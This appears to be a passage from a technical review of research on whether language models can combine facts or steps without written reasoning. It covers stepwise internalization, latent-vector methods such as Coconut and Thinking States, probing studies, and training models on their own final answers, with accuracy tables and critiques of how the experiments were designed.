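Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, tested stepwise internalization on two-hop factual questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in five ways, including their own new method, on two versions of the dataset. In the Full Knowledge version, the fine-tuning data contains the facts the questions require. For the Parametric Knowledge version, they filtered the questions to match what the model already knew from pretraining.

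Two of the methods use extra hidden steps. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model does not turn its last hidden state into a word but feeds it back in as the next input, several times before answering. Training starts with written steps and replaces them in stages with these hidden states.

Thinking States, the new method, processes the question a few tokens at a time. After each group of tokens, a small added network writes in words anything the model can already infer. A second added network compresses those words into vectors, which the model adds to the next group of input tokens. For the question about *Imagine*, the first network could write "John Lennon" as soon as the model has processed the title.

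The table shows accuracy on both versions and on a set of school mathematics problems similar to GSM8K.

| | Before the answer | Full Knowledge | Parametric Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing | 33.5% | 31.9% | 34.1% |
| Stepwise internalization | Nothing | 28.8% | 36.3% | 34.0% |
| Coconut | Hidden vectors | 33.7% | 32.6% | 32.7% |
| Thinking States | Hidden words | 54.9% | 43.1% | 42.2% |
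| Written steps | Visible words | 54.8% | 43.1% | 60.5% |

Only the first two methods answer directly in a single pass. Coconut shows no steps, but each vector it feeds back passes through all the layers again, much as in a looped transformer. Thinking States can write the bridge entity in ordinary words that are kept out of the visible text, so it could match written reasoning without latent composition. On these questions, it was only about 1.2 times as fast as visible written reasoning, while giving the answer alone was about twice as fast.

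Comparing the first two rows shows what internalization adds to direct answers. The internalized model scored 4.6 points lower on Full Knowledge and 4.4 points higher on Parametric Knowledge, where written steps added 11 points. One possible reason the results differ is that the model had to learn the Full Knowledge facts during fine-tuning, and models are much worse at combining such facts than facts from pretraining. But both differences may be partly due to chance. Amos and colleagues don't report how many questions they used or whether they repeated the training. With 1,000 test questions, a 4-point difference would be on the borderline of what chance could explain.

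The paper also doesn't describe how the questions were divided between training and testing. If the same facts or bridges appear in both, the model could have memorized some answers. The filter for Parametric Knowledge doesn't seem very strict, because a model that knew both facts for every question should score far more than 43% when it can write out the steps. These figures therefore don't measure a compositionality gap.

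Stepwise internalization may work better than this test indicates. On the mathematics problems, the method did no better than training on answers alone, whereas Deng and colleagues found a gain for all four of their models. Amos and colleagues ran it mostly with the default settings of the Coconut code, and a method this sensitive to its deletion schedule may need tuning for each model. The method's gains could also depend on the model in some other way, as Phi-3's small improvement suggests.

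Coconut's results are perhaps more surprising. It scored less than a point above answers alone on both sets of two-hop questions, even though its hidden vectors should get around the layer-order problem. On the mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed between 31% and 33% as Amos and colleagues increased the number of vectors from 6 to 21. Coconut's vectors aren't explicitly trained to represent the bridge, whereas Thinking States learns from labelled steps. An extra pass through the layers probably helps little if the model hasn't learned what to put into it.

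### Looking for the intermediate results

A correct direct answer doesn't show whether an internalized model has worked out the steps it no longer writes. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, investigated this in the Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on school mathematics. Yu gave the model chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and asked for A. Yu also trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden representation at the last token of the prompt, to test whether it could recover each value in the chain.

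In the internalized Mistral, each value became readable in later layers than the one before it. The calculation also started later in longer problems. The second value began to emerge clearly around layer 20 when the chain had three values and around layer 23 when it had four. With five, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two. Yu chose the values independently of each other, so a classifier could not have inferred one from another.

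Yu compared this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model with no internalization training, which simply received an instruction to answer directly. The classifiers could find the first and last values in this model but hardly any in between. Yu suggests that it guesses from experience instead of calculating. But the classifiers looked at only one token, and the model could have worked out D and C at earlier positions, as it read those equations. The accuracy figures suggest that something like this may have happened:

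| Values in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original order | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, equations reversed | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen, original order | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, equations reversed | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |

All the values lie between 0 and 19, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. When the equations come in reverse, the model reads A = B − 1 before it knows B, and it can't calculate anything until it reaches E = 8 at the end. Both models did much worse in this order, and almost none of the values were readable in Mistral. With written steps, Qwen models of several sizes scored nearly 100% in either order. What Mistral had internalized evidently depended on the order of the equations, and two-hop questions often give the relations in reverse, as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" does.

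Yu's experiment includes no Mistral model trained on answers alone, so it can't show that internalization produced the step-by-step pattern. Yu also didn't test whether the model uses the values the classifiers found. In the artificial world of Ye and colleagues, the bridge was readable even before the model could answer new questions.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a model uses its intermediate results. They studied CODI, a method related to Coconut in which a single model learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with a few hidden vectors. Training makes the model's representation just before the answer similar in both cases. Their main model had three layers and six hidden vectors. At each step of a problem, it had to multiply the current number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. With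 the inputs 4, 9 and 2, the intermediate result is 37 and the answer is 25.

On these two-hop problems, the intermediate result was readable at all six hidden vectors. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which made the intermediate result wrong, and restored the original representation at the first hidden vector. The model gave the original answer again in about 80% of cases. When they blocked attention from the answer position to the hidden vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The model therefore calculates the intermediate result and depends on it.

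With three hops, both intermediate results were readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were, and even 20 hidden vectors didn't reliably make the earlier ones readable on long problems. The model can answer without them because many of the updates erase information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of the earlier calculation no longer affects the answer. When Liang and Pan divided by the prime number 41 instead, no update erased information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

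They found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables, which are closer to stored facts. On long chains, the model kept a readable late result only when some tables sent several inputs to the same output. If this carries over to facts, relations such as "spouse", where each person has a different answer, should be harder to chain than relations such as "country of birth", where many people have the same answer.

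These findings show that a model can learn from full written reasoning and still work out only some of the steps internally. They don't measure what an internalized model can do in a single pass, because CODI uses hidden steps before it answers.

### Facts the model has never practised combining

The most informative test would be to train a model by stepwise internalization and then ask it direct two-hop questions about facts it knows but has never practised combining. Few researchers seem to have tried the method on stored facts, and Amos and colleagues don't say whether their test questions included any such facts.

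Real facts would make a fairer test of gradual removal than the wholly invented people used by Balesni and colleagues. Accuracy on direct answers about those people started at zero, so another zero would show little. For comparison, a second copy of the model would need to train on the same questions with answers alone. The researchers would also need to check that both copies could still recall the single facts after training.

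In the work on small transformers, ordinary direct-answer training did not teach models to use an isolated fact as the second hop. There is little reason to expect stepwise internalization to do so, because once all the steps are gone, it trains on the same text. It might still reduce the number of examples a model needs, which otherwise grows steeply with the number of hops. The method is more promising for facts from pretraining, because a large model can already use many of them as the second hop.

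## Training a model on the final answers its own reasoning produced

A simpler method than stepwise internalization deletes all the written steps at once instead of a few tokens at a time. A model first answers many questions with written steps, or by splitting each one into simpler questions. Researchers then remove answers that look unreliable, discard the steps, and fine-tune the same model to give the remaining answers immediately.

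Training a model on its own final answers has worked fairly well on multi-hop questions when the prompt contains the facts. In one experiment, it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written steps from 43% to 59%. There seems to be no comparable test in which the model has to recall the facts from memory.

### One question from start to finish

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four hops. Each question comes with 20 passages of text and a list of the simpler questions it breaks down into. One of them asks when the state where Michael Schwerner died became a right-to-work state. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model turned it into a training example as follows:

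1. The model read the passages and the first sub-question, which asks for Schwerner's place of death. It answered "Mississippi".
2. A program put that answer into the second sub-question, which became "when did Mississippi become a right to work state". The model saw this together with the original question and answered "1954".
3. A filter checked that both answers were short and appeared in the passages or the question. It never compared them with the correct answers.
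4. The final training example contained the passages, the original question and "1954". The sub-questions and the model's first answer were gone.

The loss covers only the final answer, as in ordinary training on direct answers. When that answer is correct, the training example is identical to one in which a person supplied "1954". The method therefore helps when correct answers are scarce, but it doesn't teach the network the steps from Schwerner to 1954. Stepwise internalization trains on those steps at first, and trace distillation trains on them throughout.

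### Early successes and a failure on mathematics

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. In their terms, borrowed from psychology, System 1 means answering directly and System 2 means any procedure that generates other text first. For questions with one right answer, they sampled several answers and kept the most common one.

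| | Before training | With the procedure | After training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer despite biased text in the prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |

For the first two tasks, the model rewrote the question in more detail before answering it. For the third, it rewrote the prompt to remove the biased or irrelevant parts.

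The trained model beat the procedure on two of the tasks, partly because it was trained on the most common of several answers, which is more reliable than a single answer. Without this filter, accuracy on the last-letter task after training was 87.5%. Yu, Xu and colleagues also trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it reached 69.5% on that task. More than half of the gain on the task therefore didn't depend on rewriting the question. The same control didn't improve accuracy on coin flips.

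The first two results are probably not for answers given without written reasoning. After training, replies averaged about 25 tokens on the last-letter task and 50 on coin flips, while a direct answer to either needs only a few. The researchers discarded the rewritten question but kept the reply, which may have included some working that the model would have learned to write.

Reply length is an even bigger problem in newer work on hybrid models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off, before and after training. Its replies grew from about 3,700 tokens to 14,000 after supervised fine-tuning, and to as many as 18,600 when the model learned from a copy of itself with thinking on. This looks like the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

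Yu, Xu and colleagues had a clearer success on a fourth task, judging which of two chatbot replies is better. In the full procedure, the model lists criteria, judges the replies on each separately, and combines the results. The researchers kept a verdict for training only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The trained model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did. But this task doesn't require one lookup to finish before the next begins, because a network can assess several criteria in parallel.

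Yu, Xu and colleagues got poor results when they applied the method to chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had the model solve each training problem ten times with written steps, kept the most common answer, and trained it on the resulting 7,461 question-answer pairs. They suggest that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks.

Bad labels must have contributed, since only 57% of the answers were correct. The filter had also removed almost nothing, because GSM8K has just 7,473 training problems. Still, better labels probably wouldn't have been enough, because the models that Deng and colleagues trained on answers alone also did much worse on GSM8K than those that wrote out the steps.

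A separate, stronger model can also provide the answers. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student model trained only on a teacher's final answers gave replies 27 times shorter than one trained on full reasoning traces, and scored 4.6% lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. There wasn't much accuracy to lose, because the student trained on traces apparently scored only about 38%, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

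### Multi-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

Shin and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on 1,024 single-hop questions with correct answers. They then trained each model on its own answers in three rounds of 512 questions each, using two-hop questions in the first round, three-hop in the second and four-hop in the third. The newest version of the model produced the answers for each round.

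The table shows accuracy on 2,417 other MuSiQue questions, before the first round and after the third. The model received the passages and the whole question, but no sub-questions.

| | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 22.4% → 33.8% | 34.0% → 50.5% | 43.1% → 59.2% |
| Three hops | 24.0% → 32.4% | 32.7% → 48.3% | 39.2% → 50.3% |
| Four hops | 21.4% → 30.4% | 31.8% → 45.1% | 38.3% → 51.5% |

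The model gave these answers without chain-of-thought reasoning. The prompt asked for only a name or a short phrase, and a reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, so "Mississippi, 1954" would have been marked wrong.

For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained other copies of the models on the same questions, using answers the copies produced directly, without sub-questions. After three rounds, the models trained on answers from sub-questions scored an average of 15.5, 11.3 and 17.1 points higher than these copies, from smallest to largest. The table implies that they gained an average of 9.6, 15.1 and 13.5 points over the starting models. The comparison training must therefore have made the smallest and largest models worse, by roughly 6 and 4 points, although Shin and colleagues describe it as making little progress.

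The quality of the training answers probably explains most of this difference. The researchers checked them against the correct answers afterwards:

| Correct training answers | Round 1, two hops | Round 2, three hops | Round 3, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, sub-questions | 44.8% | 42.3% | 49.9% |
| 2 billion, direct | 28.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| 4 billion, sub-questions | 60.5% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
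| 4 billion, direct | 44.5% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| 9 billion, sub-questions | 65.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 9 billion, direct | 53.2% | 44.7% | 46.1% |

Shin and colleagues also work out when sub-questions are sure to give better training answers. Let ε be the probability that the model gets at least one sub-question wrong, and ξ the probability that the final answer would be wrong even if every sub-answer were right. The error rate of the training answers, ρ, then satisfies

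$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi$$

Using sub-questions is therefore certain to reduce errors whenever ε + ξ is less than the error rate of direct answers. Suppose a model answers each of four sub-questions correctly 90% of the time, independently, and ξ is zero. Then ε is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the method is sure to help if direct answers are wrong more often than that. It may also help when they are wrong less often, because a wrong sub-answer doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

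### What the models may have learned

Accuracy on four-hop questions rose in the first two rounds, before the models had trained on any four-hop questions, so memorised answers can't explain that rise. Each round also had room for only 384 new training examples (64 batches of eight, with two places in each batch reserved for single-hop questions), so a model saw a typical question at most once. The researchers also left out training questions that matched a test question or one of its sub-questions.

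So the models learned something that applies to new questions, but not necessarily how to follow a chain of facts. They could have become better at finding an answer in a long prompt, or at recognising which part of a complicated question specifies what to answer. Shin and colleagues don't report how often the models get a full question wrong when they get all its sub-questions right, so we can't tell whether the compositionality gap shrank.

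The models also seem able to answer many of these questions without following the whole chain. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model got 43% of two-hop questions right and 38% of four-hop questions. If it had to get every link right, we would expect a much larger drop. In the third round, 70.5% of its training answers were correct, but more than half of those correct answers came from chains with at least one sub-answer that didn't match the reference. Some mismatches will be different names for the same thing, which this check didn't accept. Others may be real mistakes that didn't affect the final answer. For example, if only one passage gives a year in which a state became a right-to-work state, a model can answer "1954" without knowing where Schwerner died.

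Answering from supplied passages is also very different from recalling facts, and the models that Detkov and colleagues tested did far better with facts in the prompt than from memory. Training could therefore improve a model's answers from passages but not its ability to combine facts from memory without written reasoning.

Shin and colleagues also gave the starting models the sub-questions during the test. The 9-billion-parameter model then scored 63.4%, 55.7% and 43.9% on two-, three- and four-hop questions. After training, its direct answers scored 4 to 5 points lower than this on two and three hops and almost 8 points higher on four. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the trained models, which may also have become better at answering sub-questions. So the results don't show whether working in steps still helps the trained models as much as it helped the starting ones.

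### Correct training answers can still leave gaps

Shin and colleagues ran simpler experiments to find out when the method fails. One used a small transformer that could add numbers of up to seven digits. The transformer solved short sums, and a program joined them into longer ones for it to train on. For example, the program combined 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. After eight rounds, accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits had risen from 0% to 93.7%.

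This worked only because a filter removed every sum with a carry from one block to the next, where joining the blocks' results gives the wrong answer. Without the filter, accuracy reached 33.5%. The model trained with the filter could still solve test sums with such carries, presumably because its training sums included carries within blocks.

In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. The researchers joined two strings and used the longer of their two longest runs as the training answer, leaving out cases where a run continued across the join. Nearly all the remaining answers were correct, but none of the remaining joined strings contained a run longer than those in the original strings. Overall accuracy reached 97.6%, but it was close to zero on strings where a run across the join was three digits longer than any run in either half.

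A similar gap could appear with stored facts. A model can produce reliable two-hop training answers only for questions it can already solve in steps, and some facts may never be the second hop in any of those questions. In the artificial worlds of Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, ordinary transformers couldn't use a fact as the second hop unless they had trained on examples that used it that way.

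Shin and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they trained a model to chain text-processing commands. The model practised all 119 commands individually but only 89 of them in chains. On chains of two to six commands, it scored 88% if it had practised all the commands in chains, 73% if one was new to chains and 46% if all were. However, this isn't latent composition, because the model's answer lists every command in order.

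Training of this kind may also help reinforcement learning get started. In a task where the model applies five operations to a string, the model never produced a correct answer under GRPO alone, so there was nothing to reward. After a short round of training on 512 answers that the model had assembled from single operations, only 77% of which were correct, GRPO raised accuracy to 19.2%. The model wrote out every intermediate string in this task, but reinforcement learning on direct two-hop answers could also have too few correct attempts to reward, and the same preparation might help there.

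### Shortening the steps instead of removing them

A less drastic option is to keep some written steps and have the model do more work in each. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this on long chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, where the model keeps only the remainder after division by 23. A problem might state that there is one whelk, three times as many celery stalks as whelks, and four times as many cats as celery stalks.

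With full steps, the model writes 1 × 3 = 3 and then 3 × 4 = 12. A merged step is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, which shows both operations but leaves out the celery count, 3. An implicit step shows only the last operation and its result. In both shorter formats, the model has to work out the missing value without writing it down.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. The models needed more training to reach the same accuracy when each step covered more operations. The researchers found a similar pattern when they rewrote worked solutions to competition mathematics problems in the shorter formats.

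Making 64 passes through the same 6,000 examples, rather than one, improved accuracy on longer chains for models trained on merged steps but lowered it for models trained on implicit steps. Replacing the repeats with a single pass through 384,000 different examples, which takes the same amount of computation, helped both of these shorter formats more than it helped full steps. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that models trained on implicit steps are more likely to memorise the examples or become tied to a particular length.

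This is a bad sign for training on final answers alone, where the model has to solve the whole problem in a single silent step. The experiments used steps of two or four operations, so they don't show how quickly the need for data would grow for longer steps. The trend fits the poor GSM8K results that Yu, Xu and colleagues obtained by repeatedly training on fewer than 7,500 problems.

Models trained on steps of two operations also failed on chains with an odd number of operations, where their accuracy was close to the 4% expected from guessing. A chain of five needs two double steps and one single step, and their training data contained no single steps. They could still solve much longer chains with an even number of operations. They had apparently learned to carry out pairs of operations without learning to use each operation separately.

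Reinforcement learning largely fixed this, although it rewarded only the final answer. Matsutani and colleagues trained the models on chains of 9 to 15 operations, and accuracy on longer odd-numbered chains rose well above chance. The models' replies grew much longer, then shortened again. The researchers suggest that the models began by writing out every operation, then went back to double steps, with a single step for the leftover operation. If so, reinforcement learning helped by making the models write more, and the result is not evidence that it improves direct answers.

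### Memorised answers and new combinations

The most serious objection to this kind of training is that the model may only memorise the answers. Suppose a model reasons in writing that the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono, and is then trained on only the question and the answer "Yoko Ono". If it later answers the question correctly, it may be identifying Lennon internally and then recalling his spouse, or it may have memorised a direct link from the song to Ono. Its accuracy and compositionality gap on the training questions would be the same either way.

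To tell the two apart, researchers have to test the model on combinations of facts that were not in the training questions. They also need to make sure the model doesn't write out steps during the test.

| | New combinations in the test | No written steps in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters and coin flips | Yes | Unclear |
| Judging chatbot replies | Yes | Yes |
| School mathematics | Yes | Yes, but accuracy was poor |
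| MuSiQue questions | Yes | Yes |
| Merged and implicit arithmetic steps | Yes | No |

Of these, only the MuSiQue experiment shows an improvement on multi-hop questions under both conditions. None of the experiments tests whether a model can combine stored facts without written reasoning.

Earlier results are mixed. Balesni and colleagues found that training on correct direct answers about invented people didn't help their models answer questions about new people. But Ye and colleagues found that similar training eventually taught a transformer to make new combinations of facts it had practised.

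An experiment with real facts could show which result carries over. Researchers would train a model on its own final answers, then ask it for direct answers to two sets of new combinations. The sets would differ in whether their second facts had served as second hops in training. A second copy of the model, trained only on the separate facts, would show how much of any improvement came from better recall.
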